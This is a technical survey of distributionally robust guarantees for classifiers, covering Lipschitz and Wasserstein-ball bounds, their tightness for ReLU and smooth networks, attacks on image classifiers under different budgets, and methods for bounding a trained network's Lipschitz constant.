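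In the example on [−3, 3], this distribution is a single data point at x = 3. The worst case is 2 for every budget ρ, while the Lipschitz bound is 2 + ρ. So the tightness result rules out a better guarantee that covers every dataset. For a particular dataset, the gap between the bound and the worst case may be much smaller or just as large.

A simulation by Cranko and colleagues shows that a non-convex loss need not make the bound loose. They generated 100 random classifiers, each a weighted sum of 100 smooth bumps centred on MNIST digits, with weights between −2 and 2. For every classifier, the Lipschitz bound was close to the loss that projected gradient descent achieved. Since the attack gives a lower bound on adversarial risk, the true value must lie in the narrow range between the two. But each bump was about as wide as the typical distance between two images, so a small change to the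 input had little effect on the slope. The simulation did not include deep networks, whose slopes can change over much shorter distances.

### ReLU networks and unbounded regions

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, according to which of its units pass their input through and which output zero. Within each region the scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant, so a single matrix J contains all their slopes. Le and colleagues use this structure to bound the worst case from both sides:

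average loss + ρ·L_low ≤ R1(ρ) ≤ average loss + ρ·L_up.

The theorem covers almost all ReLU networks and uses the cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to several classes. The proof also covers a simpler loss, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class.

With the l2 norm, L_up is √2 times the largest factor, across all regions, by which J can stretch a change in the input. The √2 comes from the loss. If a rival class's score rises by 1 and the true class's score falls by 1, the score vector moves by √2 but the difference between the two scores changes by 2, so the loss can change by up to √2 per unit of movement in the scores.

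L_low depends on the directions in which a region is unbounded, those along which an input can move forever without leaving the region. Le and colleagues define L_low as the fastest rate at which a rival class's score gains on the true class's score, over all regions and all such directions. The adversary approaches the lower bound as in linear regression, by moving an ever smaller share of one example's mass ever further, here along the direction and in the region that give L_low. The loss eventually grows at the rate L_low, and the initial distance to that region becomes negligible relative to the total distance moved.

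A small network shows how the two constants can differ. Let h(x) = max(0, x) − ½ max(0, x − 1), which equals the one-dimensional loss above for all positive x. Let the rival class score h/2 and the true class −h/2, and let the loss be the rival score minus the true score, which is h. The slope is 1 between 0 and 1, so L_up = 1. That region is bounded, so it does not affect L_low. The region to the right of 1 is unbounded and has slope ½, so L_low = ½. For a data point at x = 2, the lower bound is exact, and the upper bound's penalty is twice the true one.

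The two constants are equal if the steepest region is unbounded in its steepest direction and moving in that direction changes the scores in the most damaging way, raising one rival class's score and lowering the true class's by the same amount. Le and colleagues show this for a classifier with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units. Checking every region of a large network is impractical, so they also offer a weaker lower bound that uses only the regions containing training examples. Training examples in bounded regions add nothing to this bound.

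For images, the lower bound disappears. Pixel values lie in a fixed interval, so every region is bounded once it excludes impossible images, and no input can be moved arbitrarily far. The formula can then give a false result. In the small network with x restricted to [−3, 3] and ρ = 2, it gives a worst case of at least 2.5, but no permitted input has a loss above 2. The exactness result therefore holds only for adversaries who can make pixels arbitrarily bright or dark. The upper bound holds with or without limits on the pixels.

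The upper constant also needs a correction when input changes are measured in the l1 norm. If the norm on input changes has exponent r and its dual has exponent s, the theorem's statement multiplies the stretch of J by 2^(1/s), but the proof derives 2^(1/r). Both factors are √2 for l2. For l-infinity, the printed factor is 2 instead of 1, so the bound is loose but valid. For l1, the printed factor is 1 instead of 2, and the upper bound can fail. It fails, for example, for a network with scores −max(0, x) for the true class and max(0, x) for the rival. The cross-entropy loss is convex and its slope approaches 2, so the true penalty is 2ρ, but the printed formula gives ρ.

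### A lower bound that fails for smooth networks

Many recent networks replace ReLUs with smooth functions, so they have no regions with constant slopes. Le and colleagues state a similar pair of bounds for these networks in their Theorem 3.3. Here L_low is the fastest rate at which a rival's score gains on the true class's score, at any point and in any direction. The definition no longer requires that an input can keep moving forever with the rival gaining at that rate.

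Without that requirement the lower bound is false, and a smooth version of their own one-dimensional example is enough to show it. Let the true class have a score of 0 and the rival a score of

x/2 + tanh(x)/2,

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The rival's score has a slope of 1 at x = 0, and the slope falls towards ½ in both directions. L_low is therefore 1. Put the only data point at x = 2, where the cross-entropy loss is 1.687.

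The loss is lower to the left of 2, and to the right its slope stays below ½ but approaches ½ far out. The anchored slope is therefore ½, and the worst case is exactly 1.687 + ρ/2. This is less than the theorem's supposed lower bound of 1.687 + ρ for any positive budget ρ. For ρ = 2, the true value is 2.687 and the supposed bound is 3.687.

The appendix describes the proof of the lower bound for smooth networks as identical to the one for ReLU networks, but that proof depends on a slope that stays constant along an infinite ray. In a smooth network, the slope at the steepest point may decay as soon as the input moves away from that point. The same construction would work if L_low were the long-run rate of gain along a ray, which is ½ in this example. Le and colleagues discuss long-run behaviour along rays, but the formula in their theorem uses the slope at a single point.

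The upper bound in Theorem 3.3 does not depend on this argument, so it remains valid for smooth networks, apart from the same misprinted factor for l1. However, the theorem no longer shows that the bound is tight for these networks. Even if L_low as defined in the theorem equals L_up, the true penalty may be much smaller than both.

### From a slope to a curve

Any bound of the form "average loss plus a constant times ρ" grows without limit as ρ increases, even when the loss is bounded. Chu replaces this straight line with a curve. Let G(t) be the largest increase in loss from moving any single training example by at most t. Chu's concave certificate is the value at t = ρ of the lowest concave curve that never falls below G.

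The certificate bounds the increase in average loss over a W1 ball of radius ρ. Moving mass a distance t raises its loss by at most G(t), which is at most the height of the concave curve at t. Because the curve is concave, its average height over several distances is at most its height at the average distance. The average distance is at most ρ and the curve never falls, so the average loss increases by at most the curve's height at ρ.

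For the data point at 2 with x in [−3, 3], G rises with slope ½ until t = 1 and then stays at ½, so it is already concave. At ρ = 2 the certificate is 0.5, which gives a bound of 2, equal to the exact worst case. The penalty ρS is the height at ρ of the lowest straight line from the origin that never falls below G, so the concave certificate is never worse than the anchored slope.

With a single training example, the certificate is always exact, because the adversary can split the mass between the points where the string touches G. With several examples it can be loose, because G depends only on the most vulnerable example at each distance. Chu therefore also derives a lower bound, in which the adversary uses the same budget ρ on every example and, for each one, moves a share ρ/t of its mass to the best distance t. For the ten inputs and a W1 budget of 0.6, the lower bound on the error rate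 is 17.6% and the upper bound is 60%. The true value is 30%, which requires the adversary to use the whole budget on the three inputs closest to the boundary.

For a Wasserstein distance of order p, Chu plots G against t^p and reads the curve at ρ^p. With the same ten inputs and a W2 budget of 0.6, the upper bound falls to 36%. The true worst case is 16.5%, because moving the more distant inputs uses a lot of the budget when distances are squared.

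The curve works even for losses with an infinite Lipschitz constant, such as the square root of the prediction error, which is infinitely steep at zero. If the adversary can shift the prediction by 0.01, this loss rises by at most 0.1, but the Lipschitz bound is infinite. The curve also tightens the bound for capped losses. For example, half the squared error, capped at ½, has a maximum slope of 1, so a shift of 3 in the prediction gives a Lipschitz penalty of 3, while Chu's limit is ½.

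### Composing the layers

The curve G is as hard to compute for a deep network as the anchored slope, because it requires finding the worst move from every training example. A practical bound has to come from the layers. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) derives one by bounding how much the hidden layers can enlarge the Wasserstein ball. If the hidden layers together have a Lipschitz constant K, moving the inputs by ρ on average moves these layers' outputs by at most Kρ on average. The last layer and cross-entropy together form a convex function of those outputs, so the exact theorem applies to that function. The penalty is ρK times the function's Lipschitz constant.

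This bound can be loose because the enlarged ball may contain hidden outputs that no input produces. Bounding K by the product of the layer constants can loosen it further with each layer. For example, max(0, x) and max(0, −y) each have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Applying the second to the output of the first gives zero for every x, so the composition has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but the product of the two constants is 1.

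Chu's layer-wise method composes functions instead of multiplying constants. An adversarial score of a layer is a concave, non-decreasing function F such that moving the layer's input by t, from any starting point, moves its output by at most F(t). The network's score is the composition of its layers' scores, in order. Its value at ρ is at least as large as the concave certificate, so it is a valid upper bound on R1(ρ).

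The method improves on the Lipschitz constant only for layers whose response levels off. For a layer of n tanh units under the l2 norm, F(t) = 2√n·tanh(t / (2√n)), and the Lipschitz constant is 1 for any n.

| Number of tanh units | F(1) | F(20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.995 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 19.4 |
| Lipschitz bound, any number | 1 | 20 |

In a wide layer, the adversary can spread the change across so many units that none levels off, and Chu's score is then nearly equal to the Lipschitz bound. The gap can be much larger for normalisation layers, which rescale their input to a roughly fixed length. With 100 coordinates and a stabilising constant of 0.00001 in the denominator, the Lipschitz constant is about 316, because the layer greatly magnifies inputs close to zero. But the output can never move by more than 20, and Chu's score at t = 1 is just under 20. The score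 is also below the Lipschitz bound for softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities.

The score does not improve on the Lipschitz bound for linear layers, ReLUs or the cross-entropy loss, because F(t) for each is its Lipschitz constant times t. For a classifier made only of these parts, the score is still the product of the layer constants times ρ. The score also has to hold from every starting point, so it loses the advantage of anchoring. In the one-dimensional example with ρ = 2, the best possible score for the loss is 1.5, which is the increase in loss when a point moves from 0 to 2. The resulting bound is 3, compared with 2.5 from the anchored slope and 3.5 from the Lipschitz constant.

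Chu tests the score on a regression problem with 1,000 random junctions from Madrid's road network. The network has two layers of 16 tanh units each and predicts the shortest travel time to the city centre from a location's two coordinates. The loss is the absolute error, and the transport cost of shifting a label by one unit is κ = 0.0001. Chu compares the adversarial score with the Lipschitz penalty and with a penalty based on the average gradient, both during training at a budget of 0.001 and over all budgets from 0 to 0.001.

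The score was below the Lipschitz penalty at every budget. It fluctuated less during training than the gradient-based penalty, which is not an upper bound. It levelled off as the budget grew, in line with the behaviour of tanh. All three penalties rose as the training loss fell, so the network became more sensitive to its inputs.

Chu plots these comparisons without tabulating the values, but the settings imply a minimum score. At the largest budget, the adversary could use it all on the labels and shift each travel time by 0.001/0.0001 = 10 units, so a valid score must be at least 10 there. The experiment is a favourable case, with two input coordinates and narrow layers of units whose outputs level off. Chu's other experiment, on MNIST image classifiers, measures the gap between training and test accuracy and does not compare the certificates.

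## Which attacks the guarantee covers

Chu proves that a loss with Lipschitz constant L has a worst-case increase of at most ρL over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, whatever the ball's order. The same bound therefore covers the usual adversary, who can move every picture by up to ρ, and the W1 adversary, who can leave most pictures unchanged and use the whole budget on those closest to the decision boundary.

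### Three nested balls

At the same radius, the W-infinity ball lies inside the W2 ball, which lies inside the W1 ball. The first inclusion holds because, if a distribution is in the W-infinity ball of radius ρ, some transport plan moves nothing further than ρ. The root mean square of the distances in that plan can't exceed the largest one, so it is at most ρ. The W2 distance is the smallest root mean square over all plans, so it is also at most ρ.

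For the second inclusion, take a distribution in the W2 ball and its best plan. The variance of the distance moved equals the average squared distance minus the square of the average distance. A variance is never negative, so the average distance is at most the root mean square, and therefore at most ρ. The W1 distance is the smallest average over all plans, so the distribution is in the W1 ball as well. A larger ball gives the adversary more choice, and hence

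R∞(ρ) ≤ R2(ρ) ≤ R1(ρ).

This is why a bound on R1 also limits adversarial risk. The example of ten correctly classified inputs at distances of 1 to 10 from the nearest error shows how much the bound may overstate that risk.

| Budget | Error rate, W-infinity | Error rate, W2 | Error rate, W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 16.5% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 59.7% | 72.5% |

With a budget of 0.6, the usual adversary can't cause any errors, because the closest input is 1 unit from the boundary. The W1 adversary leaves the seven distant inputs in place and uses their share of the budget to move the three closest ones farther.

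The inclusions do not hold in reverse. A W1 budget of ρ limits only the share of the mass that can move far. At most ρ/t of the mass can move a distance of t or more, and for W2 the limit is (ρ/t)². If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, any two images are at most 1 apart in the l-infinity norm, so a W1 budget of 8/255 is enough to replace 3.1% of the test images with any other images while keeping their labels. A W2 budget of the same size is enough to replace 0.1%.

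The Lipschitz bound doesn't reflect these differences, because ρL is the same for every order. In the earlier logistic example, with a budget of 0.1, the bound is 0.50, which is exact for W1. The worst case for W2 is only 0.356, the same as the adversarial risk. Squaring the distances makes long moves use so much of the budget that the adversary does best by moving every example by 0.1.

### A radius for each input

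Cranko and colleagues describe the average budget in terms closer to ordinary attacks. In their Theorem 2, the adversary assigns each input x a radius g(x), with an average radius of at most ρ, and then moves each input to the worst point within its radius. The resulting average loss is at most R1(ρ), because no input moves further than its radius and so the average distance moved is at most ρ. The adversary can give every input the same radius ρ, so the theorem provides a second proof that R1(ρ) bounds the adversarial risk.

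The theorem also shows that the best choice of radii does exactly as much damage as the W1 adversary if the loss is continuous on a compact set containing all the data and no single point has positive probability. A dataset fails the second condition because each of its examples has positive probability, so the theorem establishes only the inequality for datasets. The paper remarks that datasets qualify because a finite set is compact, but this addresses only the first condition.

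The equality fails, for instance, in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's example where all the data is at 0. An adversary that must pick one radius for that point gains nothing, while the W1 adversary can split the point's mass and gain close to the full 0.1.

Whether the adversary can split inputs hardly affects error rates on a large test set. The W1 adversary needs to split at most one input, when its budget runs out. An adversary who can't split inputs causes almost as many errors, falling short by less than one, which is under 0.01 percentage points on 10,000 test pictures.

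### The cost of guarding against an average budget

A rough calculation shows how much the effects of the two adversaries should differ. Suppose distances to the decision boundary are spread evenly, with a share *a* of the inputs per unit of distance. An adversary that can move each input by at most *ρ* then flips the predictions for a share *e* = *aρ* of the inputs.

The W1 adversary flips every input closer than some distance r. The average distance moved, over all inputs, is ar²/2, and setting this equal to ρ gives r = √(2ρ/a). The share flipped is then

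ar = √(2aρ) = √(2e).

For W2, the average squared distance, ar³/3, must equal ρ², so the share of inputs flipped is the cube root of 3e². If the usual adversary can cause errors on 1% of the inputs, the W2 adversary can cause them on 6.7% and the W1 adversary on 14%. The ratio of these error rates to e grows as e shrinks, so an average budget raises the error rate by the largest factor for the networks that are hardest to attack.

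Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, measured the gap on trained networks. The paper is a retitled revision of the one with the bounds for ReLU and smooth networks, which it leaves out in favour of attacks and new theorems on the choice of loss. The attacks have two stages. The first looks for a nearby misclassified version of each correctly classified picture:

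- Pick the wrong classes with the highest scores: three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ten for ImageNet.
- For each of them, take up to 16 steps of length ε/4 in the direction that closes the gap to the true class's score fastest.
- If the prediction becomes wrong, halve the interval between the last correct point and the first wrong one eight times, to land just beyond the boundary.
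- Keep the closest wrong point found for any of the classes.

In the second stage, a linear programme sets how much of each picture's probability mass moves to each of its candidate points. It maximises the error rate while keeping the average of the distances to the power p within ε^p. With one candidate per picture, the solution moves the pictures with the nearest candidates first. For W-infinity, the limit ε applies to each picture separately, so each picture moves to a misclassified point within ε if the search has found one.

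The experiments cover ten networks for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet, all from RobustBench, a public collection of models for comparing robustness. They use all 10,000 test images of each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 ImageNet images. Distances are in the l-infinity norm, with ε = 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. Le and colleagues also used other attacks to supply candidates for the second stage. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any attack reached.

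| Network | Unaltered pictures | W-infinity | W2 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.82% | 42.57% | 28.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

WRN-94-16, a very large network, had the highest accuracy of the ten CIFAR-10 models under all three kinds of budget. Its W-infinity figure comes from a minimum-margin attack, which searches for the input that gives the true class the smallest lead. The other three figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Le and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only these three networks because it is slow.

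The even-spread calculation fits WRN-94-16 surprisingly well. The usual adversary lowered the network's accuracy by 19.86 percentage points, and from this the calculation predicts drops of 49 points for W2 and 63 for W1. The measured drops were 51 and 65.

The W1 attack did this without extreme changes. It flipped 65.15% of the test pictures with a budget of 8/255 averaged over all of them, so the flipped pictures moved by at most 12.3/255 on average. None moved by more than 32/255, the furthest that 16 steps can reach. The choice of budget does not matter for a network without any defence. A standard CIFAR-10 model fell from 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures to 0.00% under all three budgets.

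Accuracy depends heavily on how the attack distributes its budget. An earlier W2 attack by Bai and colleagues, which moves each picture's whole mass to a single point, reduced WRN-94-16's accuracy to 58.72%. When Le and colleagues ran that attack at a larger budget as well, refined its points by halving and optimised the shares of mass, accuracy fell to 46.35%. Their own search lowered it by almost four more percentage points.

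All these figures come from attacks, not certificates, so the true worst-case accuracy can be lower but not higher. No valid W1 certificate at this budget can therefore guarantee WRN-94-16 an accuracy above 28.53%. If the network's true accuracy under a per-picture limit is close to 73.82%, any such certificate must guarantee less than half of that.

For the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks in the table, a W1 certificate at these budgets would have to be vacuous. Yet each network still classified at least a quarter of the test pictures correctly under every attack that limits the change to each picture. However, Le and colleagues define the ball over all real-valued inputs, and their search as printed has no step that keeps pixel values in range. A certificate that considers only pictures with pixel values in range might therefore exceed the ceiling of 28.53%.

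### Whether an average budget is realistic

An average budget is easiest to justify for unintended changes in the data. Cranko and colleagues motivate the Wasserstein ball as a measure of distrust in the distribution, which may be misspecified or known from too few samples. This gives no reason to impose the same limit on every input. If a classifier is used with a new camera, for example, most pictures may change slightly and a few, taken in fog or against the sun, may change a lot.

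Deep hedging is a similar case from finance. A neural network, typically trained on simulated price paths, chooses trades that offset the risk of a financial contract. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) describes an attack that gives each path its own budget and direction and improves both step by step, while keeping the average of the budgets, each raised to the power p, fixed. The concern is that the real market differs from the simulator, and the difference may well be concentrated in a few paths. Changes to a simulated path therefore don't need to be disguised.

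A W1 ball covers a natural change only if its radius is large enough, and the radii used for adversarial examples are probably too small. Shifting a picture with sharp black-and-white edges sideways by one pixel changes some pixel values by almost the full range, so the l-infinity size of the change is close to 1. A W1 radius of 8/255 would allow that shift in only about 3% of the pictures. A radius large enough to allow it in all of them would make the guarantee vacuous, because the adversary could then replace every picture with any other.

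A second possible justification is that the attacker has limited total effort. This requires effort to grow in proportion to the distance moved, but changing a pixel value in a digital picture by 30 takes no more work than changing it by 1. The risk of detection is a better candidate than effort. If an inspector's chance of noticing a change is proportional to its size, the expected number of detections depends only on the total distance, and an attacker who can tolerate a few detections has something like a W1 budget. This attacker also needs to see the whole batch in advance to know which pictures are close to the boundary.

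However, the usual reason for limiting changes is to keep people from noticing them, which is a condition on each picture. Leaving 9,000 pictures untouched doesn't make the changes to the other 1,000 harder to see. A bound on the average also doesn't protect any particular picture, so it doesn't help an owner who worries about a single stop sign or a single face at a door. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, a W1 budget of 8/255 allows a total change of about 314 units, while replacing one picture entirely takes at most 1.

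The per-input limit is the better model for deliberate attacks on images, where a W1 bound is useful mainly as a valid but pessimistic substitute. The average budget is a more natural choice for changes in the data, but the guarantee then needs a larger radius and perhaps a different distance measure between images.

### Converting between norms

For a change δ to an input with n coordinates,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

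The left inequality is an equality if only one coordinate changes, and the right if all coordinates change by the same amount. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55.4, so an l-infinity change of 8/255 can have an l2 length of up to 1.74. Certificates for CIFAR-10 usually report l2 radii between 0.14 and 0.42. The largest of these is less than a quarter of the radius needed to cover every l-infinity change of 8/255.

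Dividing each l2 radius by 55.4 gives the largest l-infinity change it covers. A radius of 0.14 covers changes of up to 0.6/255 in every pixel value, and a radius of 0.42 covers up to 1.9/255. For ImageNet pictures at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, √n is about 388, so an l-infinity change of 4/255 can have an l2 length of 6.1.

An l-infinity certificate doesn't replace an l2 certificate. An attack with an l2 limit of 0.42 can change a single pixel value by 107/255, far outside an l-infinity limit of 8/255. That l-infinity limit covers every l2 change only up to a length of 8/255, or 0.031. Certified accuracies at an l2 radius of 0.14 and an l-infinity radius of 8/255 therefore measure robustness to different sets of attacks, and the higher percentage doesn't identify the more robust network.

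The same factor applies to Wasserstein balls, because changing the ground norm rescales every distance in a transport plan by at most √n. On CIFAR-10, the W1 ball of radius 8/255 in the l-infinity norm lies inside the W1 ball of radius 1.74 in the l2 norm. Lipschitz constants convert in the same way, so a loss with a constant of 1 in the l2 norm may have a constant of up to 55.4 in the l-infinity norm. Without further information about the network, the penalty for an l-infinity budget of 8/255 is therefore 1.74, which makes the bound vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. Bounding the Lipschitz constant directly in the norm of the attack avoids the conversion.

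## Computing the Lipschitz constant of a trained network

Using the bound ρL requires a value for L. A trained network's weights determine the Lipschitz constant of its scores, but no known method computes that constant quickly for every network, so L is usually an upper bound. This makes the guarantee looser but keeps it true, whereas an underestimate can make it false. Unless another norm is mentioned, the constants below are for the scores in the l2 norm. Multiplying them by √2 gives a valid Lipschitz constant for the cross-entropy loss.

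### What is hard

Within each linear region of a ReLU network, every unit is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. If there is one hidden layer, the region's slope matrix is J = M₂DM₁, where M₁ and M₂ are the weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector, over all the on/off patterns that some input produces. With 100 hidden units there may be up to about 10^30 patterns, too many to check one by one.

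Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide, for given matrices M₁ and M₂ and a number ℓ, whether the function M₂ max(0, M₁x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most ℓ. A fast exact method is therefore unlikely to exist, since an algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time would prove that P = NP. The proof starts from a known hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, and builds a network whose on/off patterns correspond to the cube's corners.

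This result concerns only the exact value, but in practice it is enough to know that the constant lies between, say, 10 and 11. Some NP-hard problems, such as packing a knapsack, have fast algorithms that always come within 1% of the best answer. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, later ruled this out for Lipschitz constants in the l1 and l-infinity norms, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. They showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer even within a factor that grows almost as fast as the network's size.

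*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that approximating the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with three layers of weights is NP-hard for any approximation factor. A two-layer network with no constant terms has a score of 0 at the zero input. Passing that network's score through one more ReLU gives a new network whose Lipschitz constant is zero exactly when the original score is never positive, which is already NP-hard to decide. An estimate that is correct within some factor must be zero when the constant is zero and positive otherwise, so it would reveal whether the original score is ever positive.

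These worst-case theorems rule out a fast algorithm that is accurate on every network, including networks that encode other hard problems. A bound may still be tight for a particular network trained on photographs, but its tightness has to be measured on the networks of interest.

### The product of the layer norms

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches a vector, and a ReLU's is 1, so computing the product requires only the weight matrices. Power iteration estimates a spectral norm by repeatedly applying the layer and its transpose to a vector and rescaling. Scaman and Virmaux run it using automatic differentiation, which makes it practical for large convolutional layers.

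The product of the layers' norms can exceed the Lipschitz constant even for a network with two hidden units, such as |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The first layer's weights turn a change of 1 in x into a change of (1, −1), so the layer's norm is √2. The second layer adds the two hidden values, so its norm is also √2. The product is 2, but |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. They differ because the second layer responds most strongly when both hidden values rise together, which no change in x can cause.

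Such mismatches compound with depth. Scaman and Virmaux analyse an idealised network in which every layer strongly favours one direction and these directions are random. Each layer of activations then multiplies the overshoot by about π, so the product for five linear layers is almost 100 times too large. They also compare the product with the steepest slope a search found in trained networks.

| Network | Product of norms | Steepest slope found |
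|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 4 layers | 33 | 6.6 |
| Two inputs, 10 layers | 19,248 | 17.1 |
| MNIST convolutional network, 4 layers | 174 | 25.5 |
| MNIST convolutional network, 10 layers | 4,500,000 | 108 |

With two inputs, a fine grid covers the input space well, so the true constant is close to the last column and nearly all of the difference is slack. The search is much less reliable for the convolutional networks, whose true constants may be well above the slopes found. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product is 36 million.

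Using the correct Lipschitz constant for each activation function is an easy way to remove some of the slack in the product bound. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, has a Lipschitz constant of ¼, not 1 as Scaman and Virmaux had stated. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, this correction divides the product by about a million. It doesn't change the bound for ReLU networks, because the Lipschitz constant of ReLU is 1.

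### Semidefinite bounds

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) obtains tighter bounds by using the fact that the slope of a ReLU is never negative. If a unit's input changes by v and its output by a, then a lies between 0 and v because the slope is between 0 and 1, so a(v − a) ≥ 0.

For |x|, suppose x changes by t and the outputs of the two hidden units change by a and b. The units' inputs change by t and −t, and the network's output by a + b. Now

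t² − (a + b)² = 2a(t − a) + 2b(−t − b) + (t − a + b)².

The slope condition makes the first two terms on the right non-negative, and the third is non-negative because it is a square. The output therefore never changes by more than the input, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

LipSDP searches for such a proof automatically. It looks for the smallest K for which K² times the squared change in input, minus the squared change in output, equals a weighted sum of the slope terms, with non-negative weights, plus a remainder that is never negative. This is a semidefinite programme, a kind of convex problem that standard solvers can handle at moderate sizes. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, note that one choice of these weights gives the product of the layer norms, so the bound from the best choice is never worse than that product.

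LipSDP can still overshoot, as three small networks show.

| Network | Product of norms | LipSDP | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) + max(0, −x) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| max(0, x) − max(0, 1 − x) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The networks max(0, x) − max(0, 1 − x) and max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1) have the same weights and differ only in a constant term. The first has slope 2 when x is between 0 and 1, because both units are on there. In the second, the units are never on together, so the slope never exceeds 1. LipSDP uses the weights and the range of activation slopes but not the constant terms, so it gives both networks the same bound, which must be at least 2 to be valid for the first.

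Fazlyab and colleagues offer a version of LipSDP with one weight per hidden unit, and a faster version with one weight per layer that gives looser bounds. On a nine-core computer, the per-unit version took about 12 minutes for a single hidden layer of 3,000 units. It took about as long for 500 layers of 100 units each (50,000 units in all), but only because they split that network into blocks of five layers and multiplied the blocks' Lipschitz constants. Multiplying the constants brings back some of the looseness that LipSDP was meant to remove.

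They also report that LipSDP nearly matched the true constant on MNIST networks with five hidden layers. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they approximated the true constant by the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. They describe this norm as a lower bound, but it isn't one in general. For max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1), it is 2, twice the true constant. The comparison does show that LipSDP was tighter than the other upper bounds they tested.

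The paper's third and most accurate version, which adds conditions on pairs of units, is not valid. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample in which a network that approximates a cosine has a Lipschitz constant of about 1, but this version allows arbitrarily small bounds. The faulty condition implies that if the inputs of two units change by the same amount, their outputs do too. That is false if one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and the other's from −5 to −4, because only the first output changes.

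### Exact search and local bounds

Constant terms matter because they determine which units can be on together. Jordan and Dimakis take them into account with LipMIP, which uses the weights, the constant terms and a bounded region of inputs to build a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and linear constraints link this variable to the unit's input. Further constraints reproduce the gradient calculation, and a solver then looks for the largest gradient norm. For max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1), the solver discards the case with both units on, because x can't be above 0 and below −1 at once.

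The result is exact in the l1 and l-infinity norms for almost every ReLU network. The exceptions are networks in which several units switch at the same point by coincidence. For instance, 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals x everywhere, but standard software computes a slope of 2 at zero instead of 1. Jordan and Dimakis prove that only a negligible share of all possible weights produce such networks.

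LipMIP's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, although stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect it to handle large image classifiers. They propose it mainly for measuring the error of faster methods on small networks.

Bound propagation also uses the constant terms but avoids the search. For a small region of inputs, it computes, layer by layer, an interval that contains every value each unit can receive. A ReLU is on throughout the region if its interval lies above zero and off if it lies below. Only the remaining units have an uncertain slope. For inputs between 1 and 3, the first unit of max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1) is always on and the second always off, so the local constant is exactly 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) lists work by Zhang and colleagues (2019) and Shi and colleagues (2022) among the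 scalable methods of this kind. Splitting the region into smaller pieces and bounding each separately gives tighter results but takes longer.

A local constant for a small ball around each image is enough to bound adversarial risk, but bounding the worst case over a W1 ball requires either a constant that holds over all permitted inputs or a bound on the anchored slope. Over a region this large, most units may be on for some inputs and off for others, in which case the intervals help very little.

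### How far the methods reach now

Most progress since 2019 has come from solving LipSDP faster. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits LipSDP's large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which saves time without loosening the bound. Xu and Sivaranjani's method, ECLipsE, solves a small problem at each layer in order, so its running time grows linearly with depth. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments.

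ECLipsE-Gen-Local adds local information to this approach. After each layer, it uses the bounds to work out the range of every unit's input, narrows the possible slopes and passes the result to the next layer. Xu and Sivaranjani tested it on random networks with five inputs, two outputs and up to 70 layers of 120 units. Standard LipSDP did not finish within an hour on these larger networks, so they compared their method with a version that splits the network into blocks of ten layers. On smaller networks, where the full LipSDP could run, the most accurate form of their method gave bounds about as tight as LipSDP's or tighter. As the input region shrank towards a point, the method's bound approached the exact slope there.

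Syed and Hu bound the constant without a solver. They derive several closed formulas, compute all of them and keep the smallest result. For MNIST networks with three layers and 100 to 400 units per layer, the best formula gave bounds between 17.3 and 19.0, which is 3% to 8% below the previous best closed formula. They also ran the formulas on random networks with 100 layers of up to 160 units, which shows that the formulas can handle such networks, but not how close the bounds are to the true constants.

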